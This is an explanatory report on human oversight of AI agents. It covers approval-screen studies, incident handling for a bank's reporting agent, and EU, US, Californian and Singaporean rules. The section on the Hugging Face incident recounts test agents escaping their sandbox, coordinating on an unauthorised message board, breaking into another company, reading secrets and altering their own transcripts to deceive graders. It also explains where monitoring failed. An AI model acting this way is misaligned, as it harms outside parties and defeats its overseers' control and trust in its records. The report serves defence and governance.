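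In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to do so when instructions are ambiguous. Approval is only one way to supervise an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports that the 17 experienced developers interviewed also set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the results.

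The reviewer also needs the relevant history. An email to the approved auditor looks fine until the supervisor learns that the attachment contains raw customer records and that the loan officer had asked for totals only. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval screen, each with 20 people:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
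|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The benefit of organising it is less certain, since the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Neither screen did better than the other when a violation depended on several linked steps. The last screen also relies on software that correctly tracks where the data came from, and a confidently worded but wrong summary could cause automation bias.

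A clearer screen can even give people false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

The better screens take about twice as long to read as a short description. Reviewing a hundred held emails at 33 seconds each would take the supervisor 55 minutes, so the bank has to allow for that time or send fewer emails for review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotating people between tasks, and suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that this is also a form of workplace surveillance. They also suggest that reviewers record their own view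 before they see the agent's recommendation. For example, the supervisor could decide who should receive the report before seeing whom the agent chose.

Finally, the reviewer must be free to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues say that the person who approves an action should not benefit from approving it, and that productivity targets should not punish careful checking. If the supervisor's bonus depends on how many reports go out, every refusal costs her money. If releasing an email takes one click but refusing it means filling in a form and phoning the head of lending, the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that she will refuse less often. The bank could make both choices equally quick and hold an email when nobody answers. Salerno and colleagues want people to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, the agent may reword the email and ask the supervisor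 again.

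## How does an alert about an agent become a handled incident?

Policy engines, automated reviewers and human approvers all miss things, so some harmful actions will take effect and someone will have to deal with them. That work usually starts with an alert, which is only a message that something may be wrong. The alert becomes an incident when the organisation decides it has to respond.

Suppose the bank's reporting agent starts an overnight task at 01:30 and opens 50 customer records a minute. At 02:00 a statistical check finds that it has opened 1,500 records, when a normal report needs about 220, and sends an alert to the security operations centre. The one analyst on duty has to find out what the agent is doing, judge how serious it is, bring in the right people and limit the damage. Someone then has to find the cause and fix it. Security teams have long done this for employees' accounts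 and servers, but agents make several steps harder.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack by giving agents practice tasks in isolated environments. In July 2026, agents in these tests got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to figures from the evaluation group METR in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

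| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and sees agents reach the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over a shared software service. They shut it down and rebuild it |
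| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet and have a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual account activity, and OpenAI starts to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

The alert that led to the discovery came eight days after the break-in began, and OpenAI took another day to connect the two. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. However, The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters account in which the two companies did not communicate until around 20 July.

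OpenAI's automated reviewers, which read agents' written reasoning, covered many training runs and most internal coding work but did not run on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company's earlier coverage figure of more than 99.9% was a share of internal coding traffic, so the gap could not show up in it. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it applies to customers' agents, because the tests were meant to measure everything the models could do.

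General security monitoring still worked and raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have triggered an earlier response. The gap in monitoring therefore explains only part of the delay.

### Collecting and joining the records

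The bank's alert contains an account name, a count and a time. To learn more, the analyst searches the central log system, which collects records from across the bank. She uses the account name and the time to match the agent's trace with identity and network records.

The trace shows that the task started from a schedule that loan officer 207 set up. The identity records show the agent's usual credentials in use on its usual server, and the network records show no large transfer out of the bank. A stolen password now looks less likely. An instruction planted in a customer record is still possible, because an agent that obeyed one would use the same account and server.

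Security software has traditionally looked for signs such as a login from an unfamiliar country, but an agent that misuses its own permissions may show no such signs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises firms to monitor sequences of behaviour instead of single actions. The central log system therefore needs the agent's whole trace, or at least a link to it.

Shared accounts make this matching much harder. Many of OpenAI's research tasks used the same credentials for the shared software service. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI removed those credentials from new tasks.

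### Severity and assignment

Analysts usually rate an alert by how sensitive the data is, whether the activity is still going on and whether anyone can reverse the damage. The bank's agent is still opening customer records, so the analyst rates the alert high even though no data seems to have left the bank.

Responders can rate an incident too low when its source looks innocent. When OpenAI's responders traced the June scanning to a hacking test, the explanation may have reassured them, since agents in such a test are supposed to hack. But they had also found the agents using an internal service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network, which was evidence that the test was no longer contained.

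The finding also did not reach the leaders responsible for the response. On 5 July they did not know about the message board or what it meant, although other staff had seen it in May and June. The bank can reduce this risk by attaching each new alert to all earlier alerts about the same agent, including those that analysts have closed.

The analyst needs to ask the agent's business owner whether the report could require so many records. The owner, the head of lending operations, is probably asleep at 02:00, so the inventory should also list someone who can answer at night. The analyst also alerts the compliance team, because a deadline for notifying the authorities may already be running.

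It can also be unclear which specialists should lead the response. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the incident mainly as a security matter. It later concluded that the models had resorted to improper strategies to solve hard tasks, which is a problem for the people who train them. OpenAI is now writing rules that name the teams responsible for responding. Staff will have to escalate certain behaviour, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. The activity in June would probably have met both criteria.

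### The analysts' workload

Security analysts already had too many alerts before AI agents arrived. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. The participants confirmed that their tools produce many false alarms, but most of these were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects an activity that has a legitimate explanation.

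Agents are likely to add many alerts about harmless activity because their legitimate work varies so much. Each alert also takes analysts longer to investigate, since they have to read a trace and may have to consult the business owner. If an investigation with matched records takes 30 minutes instead of 10, the alerts that the bank's two automated reviewers leave for analysts would take about 160 hours per million actions instead of 54.

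Grouping alerts by task would help the analyst, who needs only one case for the overnight task. If the bank's system raised a separate alert for every hundred records, that task would produce 40 alerts.

AI tools can also speed up an investigation, but they may fail during an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that some tools blocked requests from Hugging Face's responders because their safeguards could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The responders switched to GLM 5.2, an open model that they ran on their own computers, which also kept sensitive data inside the company. The bank could test in advance whether its tools will analyse a sample attack.

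### Containment

Containment means limiting the damage before anyone fully understands the cause. The analyst has several options:

| Action | What it does | What it doesn't solve | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require approval for each action | Lets useful work continue | Bad actions that the approver misses | Slower work and tired approvers |
| Pause the agent | Prevents its next action | Use of its credentials by someone else | Half-finished tasks |
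| Revoke its credentials | Locks out anyone who uses them | Other accounts that the agent has created or obtained | Failures in other programs that share them |
| Undo its actions | Restores altered records | Data that someone has already read or received | Loss of later, correct changes |

Requiring approval is the mildest option. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarises advice from Amazon's cloud business, which interviewed 154 executives. The company recommends that firms give agents more autonomy only as they prove reliable, and keep the option to reduce it again. Amazon's cloud business sells AI services itself. Its advice suits an agent that makes occasional mistakes better than one that is copying customer data.

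Speed is often a reason to choose a stronger option. The bank's analyst spends 50 minutes on her checks and pauses the agent at 02:50. By then it has opened 4,000 records, 2,500 of them after the alert. An automatic pause at the time of the alert, 02:00, would have stopped the agent from opening those 2,500.

OpenAI's responders faced the same problem on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and they began to stop the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account.

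A sudden stop can also do harm. Suppose another of the bank's agents is recording 300 loan repayments and a pause interrupts it after 180. The other 120 borrowers now appear overdue and may have to pay late fees. If someone restarts the task from the beginning, the bank might credit the first 180 borrowers twice. It would be safer to let the agent finish the current repayment before it stops, and to give each repayment a unique number so the loan system ignores duplicates.

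The reporting agent only reads records and writes a report, so pausing it by mistake would do little more than delay the report. An automatic pause makes sense for this agent but could be dangerous for the one that records repayments. The bank should decide in advance whether each agent can be paused automatically, and record the decision in the inventory, along with who may override it.

Responders also have to preserve evidence. If the analyst deletes the agent's working files, she may never find out what redirected it. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside account the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own breach, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same incident.

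Blocking the method an agent used may not be enough. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed one route and rebuilt the software service, which happened to erase the message board. The tests then resumed with the same research model, and its agents found another way out within about a day. After 19 July, OpenAI blocked the hacking test itself, removed the software service from that environment and shut down the whole family of research models. It reported the shutdown complete by 23 July but on 29 July found one more version, which a complete inventory would have helped it find sooner.

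### Attacker, instruction or model?

An incident involving an agent may have no attacker for investigators to look for, unlike an ordinary break-in. Two public vocabularies help investigators describe what they find. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, issued a list of ten main risks for agentic applications in December 2025. MITRE ATLAS, which the US nonprofit MITRE maintains, catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems.

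| Possible cause at the bank | Evidence to look for | Closest OWASP category |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the agent's credentials | Actions that are in the database log but not in the trace | Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Planted text redirected the agent | Instructions in something it read just before its behaviour changed | Agent Goal Hijack |
| A person gave it a vague instruction | A request that could reasonably cover 4,000 records | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
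| The model went beyond a clear instruction | No request or text that explains the action | Rogue Agents |

Shared labels let the bank search its past cases and compare them with those of other firms. ATLAS has entries that fit the first two causes, including "prompt injection" for planted instructions. It fits the other two less well because it describes what adversaries do. An analyst who has to choose an attack technique might look for an intruder when there isn't one, so the form should allow "cause unknown".

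The causes can also overlap. Suppose the loan officer's scheduled request for "anything relevant about connected borrowers" has not changed in months. The trace shows that a new version of the supplier's model handled it for the first time that night. Investigators run the request ten times with each version on test data. The old version never opens more than 260 records, but the new one opens over 3,000 in seven of its ten runs, so a single test would have had a 30% chance of looking normal. The vague instruction was harmless until the model changed.

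OpenAI also found several causes. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The research model's training had encouraged persistence and sometimes rewarded cheating. Agents also took on goals from one another's messages.

The evidence may be unreliable. Some agents tried to alter their own transcripts because they expected an automated grader to read them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's finding that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful, small-scale alterations. METR could not rule out better alterations that it had missed. OpenAI says that it observed attempts to manipulate the records of agents' tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records.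 Either way, investigators need logs that the agent cannot change, such as the database's own record of what the agent opened.

The volume of agent activity is another obstacle. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions covering five days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside investigation at OpenAI, which had three investigators. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that they had six days to study more than a thousand long transcripts. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They had no access to the main research model and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Jackson and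 Ford object that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw.

### Repair and closure

The bank has to fix several things. The loan officer rewrites the request to name the borrowers it covers. A new rule in the policy engine pauses any report task after 500 records until a supervisor approves more. The team that manages the agent starts testing each new model version before using it, and adds this request to the tests. After the investigators have saved what they need, someone deletes the unneeded customer data from the agent's files.

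Closing the case too early can undo this work. Before the agent restarts, someone who did not make the repairs should check that the 500-record limit works, and the business owner should approve the restart. The compliance team records its decision on notification and its reasons. OpenAI's decision to resume its tests on 7 July shows why a restart needs as much care as a shutdown. OpenAI's new procedures will specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

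Other organisations may also need to know. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had told the police about the attack before it learned whose agents were responsible. A firm whose agent causes trouble elsewhere may first hear about it from the victim, so it needs a contact point where outsiders can report an agent's behaviour. In September, OpenAI also published six reports of other cases alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour.

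### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires automated review of agents' written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if the responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building tools to halt every test of a given type at once and to end a test if nobody answers the page.

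These changes are expensive. SecurityWeek describes a "substantial compute tax" from the monitoring, and OpenAI also paused some training while it strengthened its security.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made this estimate by applying monitors to an incident it had already studied in detail. It had also used hindsight from its review of past records to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. The estimate therefore provides little evidence of how soon the system would detect an unfamiliar problem.

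Paging someone earlier would also have helped only if that person had acted. Staff received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule addresses this more directly than better detection does, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and someone could still have rated the June alert as less severe.

The rule also depends on severe alerts being rare. If the bank adopted it, one analyst who needed the full 30 minutes for each alert could investigate 16 in an eight-hour shift. Each additional alert would pause an agent even if nothing was wrong, which might tempt the bank to rate fewer alerts as severe.

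## What do laws and standards require?

When the bank's agent opened 4,000 customer records overnight, the compliance team had to find out whether it must notify anyone, and how soon. The answer depends on where the bank operates, what the agent is for and who built it. The documents that apply include binding laws, guidance from regulators, and voluntary standards that firms adopt because customers ask for proof.

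The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed monitoring duties, but most of them apply only to high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley's list of high-risk systems covers employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. The bank's reporting agent is probably not high-risk, but a small change in its job could make it so, and the bank needs to know which duties would then apply.

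### Who owes the duties in the AI Act, and from when

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that buys a finished agent is normally a deployer. If the bank builds an agent on a rented model and runs it under its own name, it is both a provider and a deployer.

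A deployer also becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider must then share documentation and known failures, and give technical access for testing. It does not have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank should look for such a clause before it gives an agent it bought a new task.

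The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of these rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

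| Duty for a stand-alone high-risk system | Who owes it | Article | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging | Provider | 12 | 2 December 2027 |
| Make human oversight possible | Provider | 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer, for logs each controls | 19 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Assign overseers and monitor the system in use | Deployer | 26 | 2 December 2027 |
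| Collect and analyse data on performance after release | Provider | 72 | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Report serious incidents | Provider | 73 | 2 August 2026, on paper |

The last two dates are earlier because the postponement covers only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* accordingly gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. Both duties will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because the rule that classifies stand-alone systems as high-risk is also postponed, and Article 72 requires providers to check compliance with requirements that do not apply yet.

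Systems already in use by the new date are also exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

The exemption for older systems may not last long for agents. Suppose the bank starts using a credit-scoring agent in November 2027 and the supplier replaces the agent's model three months later. The regulation does not specify whether a new model is a significant change in design. But a new model version helped cause the overnight incident, so the bank would find it hard to argue that every such replacement is minor.

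### Logs and how long to keep them

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes marked. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system after release and the deployer monitor its daily use.

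The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. Providers of other systems have to work out the fields from the purposes the Act gives for logging. OpenTelemetry's default settings would probably fall short, because they omit the recipients of an agent's emails, and a log without those would hardly help anyone recognise a leak. Article 12 does not require hash chains or any other protection against later changes to the record.

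Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The Act allows other laws, data protection law in particular, to set a different period. If the bank deleted its logs after six months, an auditor who arrived in January to examine the previous year would find no logs from before July. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

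The words "under their control" limit the bank's duty to keep logs. When an agent runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may hold the only full trace, which that duty would not cover. The bank therefore needs a contract that gives it a copy of the trace. A regulator can demand the logs from the provider with a reasoned request.

### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output.

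Overseers need a way to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state". A button that simply cuts off the bank's repayment agent partway through a task would not meet this requirement.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight that matches a system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require a person to approve every action. A provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Only remote biometric identification needs confirmation by at least two people, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

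The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supervisor who loses her bonus for refusing emails arguably lacks real authority. But neither article sets a minimum share of harmful actions that overseers must catch, so even the low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers would not breach any figure in the Act.

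Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to setting a numerical requirement. Before releasing a high-risk system, providers must test it against metrics and probability thresholds that they have chosen themselves in advance. The article does not mention the performance of human reviewers.

### Monitoring after release

Deployers must monitor a high-risk system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use, so the duty is vague if the instructions are. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

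The European Commission's *Article 72* gives providers a broader task. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use it to check that the system still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. That would cover a credit agent that gets its data from another company's agent.

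This monitoring must follow a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, was originally supposed to adopt a binding template for the plan. Under the 2026 amendment, it must instead publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The regulation's preamble calls the template voluntary, but the plan is still compulsory.

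The EU made the change to let providers tailor monitoring to their organisation. That makes sense for agents, whose tools and tasks vary widely. However, regulators will probably find it harder to compare providers' plans. Anyone who waits for the guidance could also have only three months before the high-risk rules apply.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences:

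- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An agent that behaves strangely without any of these effects does not trigger a report under Article 73. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. The latest dates run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident or, where applicable, when the deployer does:

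| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider may submit an incomplete first report if it completes it later. It must also investigate, but before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An engineer who replaces the model to see whether the problem disappears could break this rule.

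A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting rules apply to the deployer. Reports normally go to the authority in the country where the incident happened. When the same company makes both the model and the system, reports go to the EU's AI Office, with exceptions. One exception is that national authorities continue to supervise financial institutions' AI systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting form.

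Older laws can require a report much sooner, whether or not the agent is high-risk. The GDPR, as it has applied since 2018, requires an organisation to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance, normally requires a firm to send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

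If the report sent to the outside consultancy contained personal data, it is the clearer case for a GDPR notice. In the overnight task, the records may never have left the bank, so the compliance team might conclude that the risk to customers was low. The team would still have to document the breach and its reasoning.

### How banks can use their existing rules

Several clauses let financial institutions meet AI Act duties through the governance rules they already follow. These clauses differ in how much they relieve a bank of:

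| Duty | What the clause allows |
|---|---|
| Provider's quality management system (Article 17) | Following financial governance rules counts as compliance, except for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting |
| Deployer's monitoring (Article 26) | Following financial governance rules counts as compliance |
| Log storage (Articles 19 and 26) | The bank keeps the logs with the records that financial law already requires |
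| Provider's monitoring after release (Article 72) | For some systems, including credit scoring, the bank can add the required elements to an existing monitoring system if protection is equivalent |

A related clause in Article 73 applies beyond finance. If another EU law imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of a stand-alone high-risk system, the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights rules. The article does not list the equivalent laws.

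The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, has compared the AI Act with existing rules, focusing on credit scoring. It found that the duties of deployers complement what banks already do, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. Banks must already manage and monitor risks under capital rules, keep records under capital and payments rules, and report major technology incidents under DORA.

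These clauses let a bank avoid running two monitoring systems with different owners, but they also make its AI oversight only as good as the older financial rules. A bank could have sound committees, risk reports and audits without anyone ever reading an agent's trace. If its supervisor accepts those arrangements under financial law, the AI Act's monitoring duty for deployers requires nothing more.

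The clause in Article 26 is also ambiguous because it covers "the monitoring obligation", but the same paragraph contains the duties to suspend a risky system and report incidents. On a narrow reading, those two duties still apply in full, and a bank would be unwise to assume otherwise. The clauses do not remove the duty to assign competent overseers or follow the provider's instructions.

### Guidance for US banks

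In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise many US banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, have independent staff validate them and monitor how they performed. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. That definition covers a credit-scoring formula but not an agent that writes a report and emails it.

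In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance expressly excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and quickly changing. It still covers a conventional scoring model that an agent uses as a tool. The bank might therefore have to validate the score but not the agent that decides when to request it and who receives it.

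This guidance does not have the force of law, and an agent outside its scope is still subject to supervision. US banks must still operate safely and protect customer data. They must also tell their regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred, even if an agent caused it.

### Incident duties for AI developers in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, so it would cover the largest AI laboratories but not a bank that rents their models. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable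 authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without authorisation, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident
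- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count as a reportable incident. The reporting thresholds are so high that a developer could lose control of hundreds of agents for weeks without clearly being required to report it to the state. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no death or injury was reported, so the loss-of-control category would not apply. Some agents altered their own transcripts, which might count as deception, but a lawyer would also have to show that this materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

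Under the law, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, apply to systems that have been marketed or put into service. Separate EU rules require makers of the most capable general-purpose models, among other duties, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

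### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically about agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to assess risks in advance, limit what each agent can reach, make named people accountable, use technical safeguards throughout an agent's life, and help users act responsibly. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action, and regular checks on whether that approval works.

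The framework is voluntary. The guidelines that Singapore's central bank issued in October 2026 matter more for a bank. The central bank can consider a firm's compliance with such guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk, although breaking them is not an offence in itself.

### What certificates and standards attest

A supplier that wants to sell the bank an agent may offer a certificate or report in place of detailed answers. These documents differ in who examined what:

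| Document | Who examines the firm | What the result attests |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The firm has a management system for AI that meets the standard, within a stated scope |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No official examiner | Nothing official, since NIST issues no certificates |
| SOC 2 report, Type 1 | An independent accounting firm | The controls in scope were suitably designed on a particular date |
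| SOC 2 report, Type 2 | An independent accounting firm | Those controls were suitably designed and also operated effectively over a stated period |

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and correction of failures. Certification shows that a firm runs this process, but it does not establish that a particular agent is safe or that anyone reading its traces would notice a leak.

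The NIST framework, also from 2023, arranges risk work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Firms can adopt as much of it as they like. A claim that a product is "aligned with NIST" reflects the judgement of the firm or a consultant it hired.

SOC 2 reports follow criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 2 report is the only document in the table based on direct tests of whether individual controls operated over time, so it comes closest to the evidence the bank's auditor wants. But the supplier decides which systems to include, so a report on its login system and servers might leave out the policy engine that checks the agent's emails. The bank has to read the scope description and the list of exceptions, where the accountants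 record the tests that a control failed.

None of these documents proves compliance with the AI Act. Under the Act, a provider is legally presumed to comply if it follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU cites in its Official Journal. A firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may find the Act's paperwork easier, but it still has to meet each duty.

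### Is the bank's agent high-risk?

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's ordinary definitions already cover them, and that the high-risk rules apply only to agents classified as high-risk. Under the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its purpose is on the Act's list of sensitive uses.

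The relevant entry for a lender covers systems meant to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or set their credit score, except to detect fraud. The reporting agent summarises overdue loans to companies for a regional manager. It does not judge whether any individual can repay, so it falls outside the high-risk rules. Small changes could alter that:

| The agent's job | Likely classification |
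|---|---|
| Summarise companies' overdue loans | Not high-risk |
| Sort the documents in an individual's loan application | Possibly exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Score a sole trader's ability to repay | High-risk, because a sole trader is a natural person |
| Send individuals' payment histories to another agent that scores them | Probably high-risk |

An exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or behaviour. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form.

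The last row of the table reflects the draft guidelines. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, these cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A bank could not avoid the rules by dividing credit scoring among several agents that each do a harmless-looking part. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

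Many other workplace agents fall outside the high-risk rules because the list is based on a system's purpose, not its autonomy or how many records it can open. A simple program that ranks job applicants is usually high-risk, while a coding agent that could delete a company's main database usually is not. Agents outside the list must still obey the Act's bans on certain practices, and since August 2026 some that deal with people or generate content must also meet transparency rules. For the reporting agent, the strictest duties come from the GDPR and banking law.

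Software that monitors an agent can be high-risk under the Act even when the agent is not. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If the bank used a language model to grade how carefully its supervisor reviews outgoing emails, that model could fall under the high-risk rules, and from December 2027 the bank would have to tell her and her workplace representatives before using it.

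## How is AI oversight built into existing compliance work?

The bank already uses a risk register, access reviews, change requests and audits to meet its legal duties and follow its own policies. Much of this routine can also cover agents, but its designers expected software to stay the same between reviews.

Many companies base their controls, especially those for financial reporting, on a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a body funded by five accounting, finance and audit associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies this framework to generative AI, including agents. The paper gives enough advice on owners, thresholds, evidence and repairs to build a complete control.

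### One control, from rule to correction

The bank's rule is that customer data may not leave the bank without approval. Nobody can test whether an agent follows this rule until the compliance team defines its terms. The team decides that customer data includes anything an agent writes after reading a customer record. Data counts as leaving the bank when an outsider can open it, by whatever route. Approval means a named supervisor has opened the message and released it.

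The technical check is a sequence rule in the policy engine. If an agent has read customer data during a task, the engine holds any email or shared file that the agent then tries to send outside. If the engine stops working, nothing goes out.

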